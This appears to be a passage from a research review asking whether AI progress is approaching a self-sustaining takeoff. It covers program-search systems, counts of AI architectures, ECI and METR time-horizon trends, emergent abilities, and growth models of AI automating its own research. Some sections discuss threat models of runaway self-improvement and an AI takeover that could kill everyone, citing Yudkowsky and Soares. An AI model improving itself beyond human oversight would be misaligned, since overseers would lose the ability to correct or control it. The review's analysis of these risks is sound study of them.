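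| Ingredient | Date | Role in AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | early 1990s | improves programs by varying them and keeping the best |
| MAP-Elites | 2015 | keeps the best program of each type, so that the database stays varied |
| Transformer | 2017 | provides the architecture of the language model |
| Language models that write code | about 2021 | propose the changes |

The new step was to let a language model propose the changes. Genetic programming originally made them at random, and most random changes make a program worse. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits this step to AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024. As with cayenne in the small-kitchen example, the component that made genetic programming much more useful arrived late, when the method was about thirty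 years old.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built on AlphaEvolve with *CodeEvolve*, which adds crossover, a step that combines ideas from several programs. They report that their system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

This history fits recombination well, but so would the history of almost any technology, since every technology builds on earlier ones. It also leaves out inputs such as computer chips and the code the language models learned from.

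### What program search has found

According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, matrix-multiplication code, circuit designs and compiler-generated code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites new results on how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but without certain patterns.

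The clearest case of recombination is in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (Vlaskin and Altmann, 2026). Vlaskin and Altmann used a program-search system to design methods for predicting missing links in a network, such as unrecorded friendships. Across 580 networks, the system's methods ranked a real missing link above a false one 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 78.3% for human-designed methods. The system's methods followed approaches that people had already used, but selected and combined features in new ways.

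But people still do part of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding ways to pose their problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them.

Better scores don't always come from new combinations either. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, and used a language model to sort the program changes into nine types. The most common type only adjusted numerical settings. Changes that added or removed an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, and those that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times. The library result suggests that bringing in an existing tool can help more than rewriting code, but it rests on only 104 changes, and this was the only type whose labels did poorly in a human check.

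About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from partway through the mathematics runs and adjusted only their numerical settings. For 13 of them, 24 trials were enough to match or beat the best program the full run found. The later stages of those runs therefore achieved little that simple tuning could not.

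The best program in a typical run was only four to six changes away from the starting program, although the run tried about a hundred. Arthur and Polak's circuits, by contrast, grew complex by reusing earlier successful circuits many times. A program-search run also keeps its discoveries in its own database, so they join AI's stock of tools only if someone publishes or uses them.

### Is AI running out of architectures?

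Testing whether a larger toolbase speeds up invention requires counts over time. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, listed 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024 and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the running total. The curve levels off at about 142. If that is right, invention is slowing rather than taking off, and the field will produce only 17 more architectures, fewer than the 19 that appeared in 2021 alone.

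Spiro's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the ceiling is its least convincing result. The curve fits very closely (R² = 0.994), but as with patents, a running total is smooth even when the yearly numbers are not. Recent architectures have also had less time to become well known, so the list may miss more from 2023 and 2024 than from 2017. That would make the total seem to level off even if researchers were inventing as many as ever.

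The ceiling also depends on what counts as an architecture. In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 8,155 methods in AI papers, 65 times as many as Spiro's 125. Spiro's list omits training methods, though some mattered a great deal. For example, training on human feedback turned language models into useful assistants without a new architecture. The list also omits designs that companies keep secret. Architectures could therefore be levelling off while the rest of the toolbase grows.

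The number of new architectures peaked in 2017, at 16, and again in 2021. Spiro links the first peak to the transformer and the second to diffusion models, which generate images, and to CLIP, which connects images with text. This fits the view that jumps come from single key components, but the evidence for bursts is weak. Spiro measures how uneven the yearly numbers are by dividing their standard deviation by their mean, which gives 0.53. A smooth logistic curve that rises from about 5 architectures to 125 over the same years gives about 0.45, because its slope rises and then falls. Random variation in such small numbers would raise this to about 0.55. The two peaks may be real, but the yearly numbers are no more uneven than we would expect without bursts.

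Spiro also lists 14 features that different groups invented independently three to five times. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Repeated invention suggests that the ingredients were widely available and that the next step did not depend on one lucky person. However, AI researchers read each other's papers, so some of these inventions may not have been independent, and Spiro treats the counts as upper bounds. The list includes only features invented at least three times, so it can't show how common repeated invention is.

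Spiro collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed a component of an architecture, to see how much the parts matter. Performance got worse in 68% of them and better in 13%. Most parts seem to contribute, but researchers often publish such experiments to show that their own additions help. A language model extracted most of the data. Performance improved in 15.3% of all the experiments it extracted, including those with smaller changes, but in none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand. Spiro concludes that the hand-picked set was biased, but the language model may also have extracted some results incorrectly.

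### Family trees of models

Trained models leave a more direct record of reuse. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Developers can derive a new model from an old one by training it further (fine-tuning), attaching a small trained add-on, or storing its weights less precisely to save memory. They can also merge the weights of two or more models. Only merges have more than one parent, and they are much rarer than the other kinds.

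A family tree records only which models a new model came from. Fine-tuning combines a model with a data set and a training method, so a model with a single parent in the tree can still have three ingredients from the toolbase. Models therefore may not develop mostly by modification, which corresponds to the first term of the TAP equation, even though they appear to in the tree.

Growth in fine-tuned models seems to depend mainly on a supply of new base models, which are far more expensive to make. If fine-tuning sustained itself, nearly every fine-tuned model would start from another fine-tuned model. But only 40,922 of the 191,072 fine-tuning links in Laufer and colleagues' counts (21%) have a parent that is itself a recorded fine-tune, although a few lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. The ten largest families also grew along S-curves, as we would expect if each base model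 eventually loses its appeal.

The 21% figure is too low because some records are missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their origins. If 60% of fine-tuning links were missing at random, the true share would be about 54%, which is still well short of nearly all. However, the links may not be missing at random, and recent models have had little time to produce descendants.

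Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, the network may go through a phase transition in which nearly all models become connected. The transition may take longer than in a random network, because merging usually requires models with the same architecture, so many merges probably join models that are already closely related. Such a transition would be little evidence of takeoff, because most models could become related without developers inventing new ones any faster.

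### Recombination in AI papers

Research papers show how ideas combine, which family trees of models mostly miss. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,400 papers published between 1979 and 2020 at a leading conference on language processing. The researchers trained a model to find the names of algorithms in the text and linked algorithms that appeared in the same paper. The network took about two decades to become tightly connected. When an algorithm declined, it typically lost its central position before its links to other algorithms dwindled.

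This decline looks like the ageing in Solé and colleagues' models. But two algorithms can appear in the same paper because the researchers compared them, not because they combined them. An old algorithm can therefore keep its links for years because researchers use it as a baseline for newer ones. The data also end in 2020, before most of today's language models existed.

Sternlicht and Hope (2025), in *CHIMERA*, avoid the first problem by looking for abstracts in which researchers explicitly describe a recombination. They trained a language model on 364 abstracts labelled by people and applied it to AI papers from 2019 to 2024. It found 28,164 recombinations:

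| Kind | Number | Share that cross disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Blends of several concepts | 18,586 | 9.6% |
| Ideas inspired by another concept | 9,578 | 54.1% |

Researchers mostly blend concepts from within one discipline, much as a large share of patents combine closely related technologies. But they take inspiration from more distant sources. For example, one method for exploring unknown terrain with robots copied the way dogs herd sheep.

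The 28,164 recombinations link 43,393 concepts. Each recombination links two concepts, so a concept appears in only 1.3 recombinations on average, and at least 70% of the concepts must appear just once. This agrees with Arthur's observation that most new technologies never become building blocks, but the 70% figure may be too high if the same concept appears under different names. The language model also made many mistakes in a test, where about 60% of what it extracted was correct and it found only 37% of what it should have.

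New components also matter. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) sorted papers from leading AI conferences by how their ideas came about. The most common pairing, with 318 cases, was reframing a problem and introducing a new basic component. Importing an idea from elsewhere and adapting it came second, with 233. But a component that is new to AI may itself combine older ideas.

Together, these studies are good evidence that AI researchers recombine existing methods, but they don't show that having more methods makes the next invention easier. As with patents, growth in the number of researchers could explain any rise in new combinations.

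### What a test for a critical size would need

None of these studies tests whether AI's toolbase has a critical size. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) come closer than most by proposing a numerical threshold for phase transitions in AI. They measure the spread of use across AI systems by its entropy, which is high when many systems have similar shares. A phase transition occurs when entropy rises faster than a critical rate. But they leave estimating that rate to future work, and without an estimate one can call almost any major event a phase transition afterwards.

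Their definition would also exclude a sudden takeover by one system. If four systems each have a quarter of the market and one of them jumps to 90%, with the others sharing the rest equally, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.43. In any case, a critical size concerns how many new systems people can invent, which can't be measured by looking at which systems they use.

A proper test would compare areas of AI that have few methods with areas that have many. For each year, researchers would need to know how many methods were available, how many new ones appeared and how much labour and computing power went into finding them. Wu and colleagues' data could supply part of this. They cover 1,030,314 papers from 1965 to 2025. A language model sorted the 9.4 million links in the data into seven types, such as "extends", "replaces" and "uses component". For all links except background citations, a program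 checks that the supporting quotation appears in the paper, but it doesn't check whether the model chose the right type.

Researchers could use the links to estimate how many further methods each new method leads to. Before a takeoff, this number should rise towards one. Researchers would have to divide the credit for each new method among its components, however. If a new method uses three components and each gets full credit, the estimate will be three times too high.

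The test also needs a success rate, which requires a record of failures, and researchers rarely publish those. Program-search systems are an exception. Pelleriti and colleagues' data contain more than 10,000 scored programs, including 1,708 that a system rejected. These could provide a success rate for small changes to programs, though a language model chose which changes to try. Data on how often methods are lost probably matter less, because researchers can still read the papers, and often run the code, behind methods they have replaced.

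Even with all these data, the areas would not be independent. The transformer began in language processing and then spread to images, sound and biology, so a small area can draw on the whole field's toolbase. Researchers could instead compare what happened when the transformer reached areas with many existing methods and areas with few. Secrecy is harder to get around, because if leading companies publish less of what they discover, the public record could show invention slowing down while it speeds up inside those companies.

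## Whether AI capabilities show a sudden transition

AI researchers could invent methods at a steady pace and still see their systems' abilities jump, if one new method made many older ones work better. To detect such a jump, they need a measure that covers both the weak models of a few years ago and the strong ones of today. A single test rarely does, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Two measures that cover a longer period are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

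### What the two measures count

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines nearly 40 tests into the ECI. It assumes that each model has an ability C and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the test is then:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the known scores. This lets it compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of a point, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

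METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. It pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

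p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of ten hours has about an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 100-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone.

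### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which it calls a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The best ECI score has risen at a similar rate since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that OpenAI model, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

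If AI were accelerating continuously, the yearly gain should have kept growing. Suppose that ability is heading for a singularity at the start of 2030 and that the ECI rises with the logarithm of ability. For the same total gain since April 2024, the best score would have risen by about 15 points a year up to GPT-5 and 19 a year after it. The actual rates were about 17 and 16. These rates look more like a trend break than a hyperbola, but errors of three or four points in the scores would erase the difference, and the margins of error for single models are about that wide.

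The size of the break depends on a slow period just before it. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it rose by only 1.5 points. The rate of 8 points a year before the break averages these two periods, so the break may partly be a return to the earlier, faster pace. But Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and the margin of error for the December 2021 score runs from 89 to 116.

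The date of the break is also uncertain. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. But if the two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden jump moves their meeting point earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September 2024 would put the apparent break in April. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

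Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well each predicts later data. On the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well. On WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

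### What the scales hide

*General capability* compares ECI points to IQ points because modelling assumptions determine how far apart two scores are on both scales. A 15-point gain at the top of the scale therefore need not be the same improvement as a 15-point gain at the bottom.

Linear growth in ECI score corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. GPT-4 has an ECI score of 125.8 and a horizon of about 4 minutes, while GPT-5 has a score of 150 and a horizon of about 3 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every 4.4 points, which is every three and a half months at 15 points a year. A singularity would be harder to miss in ECI scores than exponential growth is, because a curve that becomes infinite at some date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

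The time horizon also distorts the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so part of the rapid doubling of their horizons came from the unevenness of the scale. This can't explain the break in the ECI, which doesn't use human times.

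### Doubling times from model to model

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks. The horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Shorter doubling times in later periods are consistent with either hyperbolic growth or a trend break.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. A penalty on steep slopes had made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size has little effect on a doubling time estimated over many doublings, but a large effect on one estimated from two neighbouring models. Before the correction, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320, which implies a doubling time of 188 days. Reducing only the second figure by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to about 420 days.

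The table therefore separates the two sets of figures. The earlier ones come from METR's January estimates, and the later ones are the rounded values given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Estimates | Models | Horizon | Days to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 830 |
| Before correction | GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 |
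| Before correction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 60 to 121 minutes | 50 |
| Before correction | o3 to GPT-5 | 121 to 214 minutes | 137 |
| Before correction | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 to 320 minutes | 188 |
| After correction | GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 194 |
| After correction | o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 107 |
| After correction | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 3 to 6 hours | 126 |
| After correction | GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 12 hours | 56 |

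In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the first set, doubling times instead lengthen after early 2025, from 50 days to 188. The last two rows of the second set, 126 days and 56, fit a hyperbola almost perfectly, but that hyperbola would have reached infinity in April 2026.

The measurements are too noisy for this kind of comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The lower end is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours, and the upper end implies a doubling time of 16 days between the two models. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays near 6 hours on those tasks, the doubling time rises from 56 days to roughly 200.

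The problem gets worse as models improve. The January set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, which sets an upper limit on the latest doubling time but not a lower limit.

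Later estimates of the overall doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. This is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) from January, whereas hyperbolic growth would require it to be shorter. But the two figures use different success rates and cover different models, so they don't establish a slowdown either.

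METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the horizons much better than a hyperbola or a straight line, but that comparison used data only up to March 2025, before much of the recent growth. Epoch AI's comparison is more recent, but it fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon, which is far more explosive than a hyperbola in the horizon itself. Neither comparison establishes whether the horizon has been growing hyperbolically since 2024. Even a perfect exponential fit wouldn't rule out a later explosion, as the two-scale TAP equation shows.

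An infinite horizon would also be less significant than an infinite toolbase. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in 1% of working hours, its horizon is about 69 hours. If it learned to catch and repair nearly all its mistakes, it might succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, but its abilities would still have limits.

### A new component or a critical stock?

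Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for a key component. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* quotes François Chollet, a co-creator of the ARC-AGI tests whom some regard as a sceptic about scaling, calling o3 a "genuine breakthrough". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains came mostly without larger training runs. That counts against the idea that progress sped up only because companies spent more on training.

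Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming. These are also the areas best suited to reinforcement learning, the new method for training reasoning models. It rewards a model for correct answers, and in these areas a computer can check the answers. If the acceleration had come from reaching a critical stock of methods, many kinds of work should have improved at once. But the tests mostly cover work that a computer can check, so they could have missed a broader improvement.

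The new component, reinforcement learning, needed others to be useful. It is decades old, but it can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them, and a weak language model rarely solves a hard problem. The method may have been of little use on such problems until language models improved, just as cayenne in the kitchen example was of little use until other ingredients were available.

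Other companies also followed quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 139 on the ECI, compared with 135 for o1-preview. This suggests that the other ingredients were already widely available. The yearly gain then stayed roughly constant, which doesn't suggest a threshold. Epoch AI cautions that companies also began to let models compute for longer on each question at about the same time, so several changes may have contributed.

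### Signs of a second break

The newest evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks from August 2026. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, on the company's own index of test scores. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of the speedup.

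This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the faster trend depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos with no change in the slope. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

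The finding is compatible with a steady ECI. On the public index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.6 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025. At 1.9 times that rate, a year would take it from 146 to about 170. The best public score of any company rose from 150 to 167 over roughly the same period. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace while the public frontier kept its own, partly by catching up and partly because its figures include models that nobody else can use. (This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as an ECI point.)

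METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and found none of the designs useful.

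Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside companies shows much slower growth than the forecasts based on METR's chart. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on the length of tasks AI can complete, but less clearly on how fast that length is growing. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both horizons are far below METR's figures, but the increase amounts to doubling about every five months. Naam's growth rate could well be lower because he looks at the 80% horizon from June to October.

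### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

An older dispute is about jumps in single abilities as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden ability to do sums. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of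 the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match.

This explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters. Someone who needs the correct total can't use an answer with only eight correct digits. Similarly, an AI system that needs ten skills for a job may become useful quite suddenly even though each skill improves gradually.

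Later work found some jumps that don't depend on the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) plotted models' test scores against their error in predicting text. On some tests, models scored no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, comes closer to the models of critical density. The researchers trained small neural networks on an artificial language and found that performance on narrow tasks began to improve suddenly once a network had learned the language's general rules. They describe this with the mathematics of percolation, which also describes how clusters merge in random networks. This is good evidence that a threshold can arise within a neural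 network. However, different abilities can cross their thresholds at different times, in which case an average over 40 tests would still rise smoothly.

### From 0.5% to 63% in six months

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

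Some of this increase comes from the scoring. The foundation divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, and squares the result. A model that solved every game with 14 times as many actions as a person would score 0.5%, and one that needed 1.8 times as many would score about 30%, so a sixtyfold rise in the score would require only an eightfold improvement in efficiency. Early models also failed to finish most games, so the real rise came from both better efficiency and more games solved.

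The software around the model matters just as much. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different setup, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference between the setups is larger than the gain in the best score from March to July or from July to September. A chart that mixed the two setups would show a much steeper jump than one that used only the standard setup. Still, the increase on the standard setup is too large for the scoring alone to explain.

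### How rare jumps are in technology

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of past progress it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a little over five years. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years on measures that people cared about, and saw no convincing reason to expect one from AI. Its later survey, Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), found ten clear jumps of at least a century, including the first nuclear weapons. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, their sample probably overstates the share of technologies that had one.

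By this measure, the jump that came with reasoning models was small. Between May and December 2024, the best ECI score rose by 10 points, whereas the old trend of 8 points a year would have added about 4.5. That put AI around eight months ahead of the old trend.

A more recent jump is larger. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without any written reasoning. It found that the time horizon had doubled yearly since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The median forecast had been that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra equals two to four years of progress at the earlier rate, though the estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the set. Gains on ARC-AGI-3 can't be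 converted into years of past progress because there was no past trend, and AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero.

The rarity of jumps is weak evidence against a critical-mass transition, because such a transition can happen without one. A society just above its critical stock of tools accelerates smoothly, and only slightly each year. AI Impacts makes the same point about self-improving AI, which would not strictly be a discontinuity but could look like one. It counters that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world.

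### Thresholds in minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that AI will probably cross a threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away if it releases slightly more, so a little more uranium is enough to make the difference. They see a similar effect in human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but are three or four times as large, and only humans have been to the moon. They add that their main argument doesn't depend on thresholds, because AI could surpass people gradually.

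AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for spaceflight or science, so the gap in those abilities between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence of how hard the steps between them were. People may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share inventions. If so, the human threshold was more like a critical stock of shared inventions, and AI has had access to that stock from the start through its training data. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, but they suggest that something else, such as better long-term memory, still could.

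The comparison with brains is weak evidence about when a threshold might come. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so AI has already gone through several size increases as large as the one from chimpanzee brains to human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where the thresholds are, so their view is hard to refute with any smooth curve drawn so far.

However, a chain reaction does give some warning, because chains of neutrons become longer as the threshold approaches, just as chains of inventions do near a critical size. An observer who adds uranium slowly will notice the change. But AI companies release new models in large steps, and a step from well below the threshold to above it would give no such warning.

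## Whether automated research makes AI progress self-sustaining

Capability scores measure how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI itself. AI can help people choose which combinations to test or do the research in their place, and these two uses have quite different consequences for growth. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, says that whether AI is a transformative investment or a bubble depends on where it enters the production function, the equation that relates research inputs to new knowledge.

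### AI as a finder of combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat AI as a tool for predicting which combinations will work. When the world's stock of knowledge is A, each researcher can draw on A^φ ideas, where φ is below 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher knows 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 200 out of 40,000, so each person knows a shrinking share of the total. A researcher's ideas form 2^(A^φ) combinations, and new knowledge arrives at this rate:

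dA/dt = c × L^λ × [2^(θ × A^φ) − 1]/θ

L is the number of researchers, λ again allows for duplicated work, and c is a constant. The search parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can find the valuable combinations among all the others. As θ approaches 0, the last factor approaches 0.69 × A^φ, and the equation takes the same form as Charles Jones's equation for new ingredients. With φ = 0.5, the last factor has these values:

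| θ | 10,000 ideas | 40,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 20,460 |

If the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls unless discoveries quadruple when the stock quadruples. Only the last row meets this condition.

Tools that find relevant papers raise φ, which permanently increases long-run growth. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, increases growth by a quarter. Tools such as Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs, raise θ. This increases growth only temporarily, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually falls back to zero as the number of combinations becomes too large for any search tool.

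The outcome depends on that assumption, because growth would eventually accelerate without limit if θ stayed at any positive value, however small. With φ = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the turning point would come at about 53,000 ideas if θ were 0.01, and at about 5.3 million if it were 0.001. Agrawal and colleagues say they prefer the version in which θ falls to zero partly because it avoids unbounded growth, which would make any reasonable growth model break down. This is a sensible reason for choosing a model, but it is not evidence that θ actually falls to zero.

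In Weitzman's model, the resources that go into testing combinations limit growth. A tool that ranks the candidates relaxes this limit by reducing the number of wasted tests. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 untested combinations would work. Testing them in random order takes about 900 tests on average to find the first. If a tool can put nine of the ten on a shortlist of 100, finding the first takes only about 10 tests on average, roughly 90 times fewer.

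Even a perfect prediction tool can't reduce the cost of an idea below the cost of one test, so better prediction can't keep raising growth unless testing also gets cheaper. The 2019 model leaves out the cost of tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a later paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, includes this cost in a model where innovators run tests in the order a prediction tool recommends.

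### When AI supplies the researchers

The feedback is stronger if AI does the research itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R stand for research input. Efficiency grows at this rate:

(dA/dt)/A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. While people do the research, R does not depend on A. If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast, which is the only rate at which the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty. This ratio, the returns parameter r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

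Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

(dA/dt)/A = k × A^(λ−β)

The new k includes the number of AI researchers per unit of efficiency. The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. If r < 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if r = 1, growth stays exponential.

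Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with AI researchers who write papers. They start with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. In the first case below, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the second, 1.5 times as many.

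| AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.71 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
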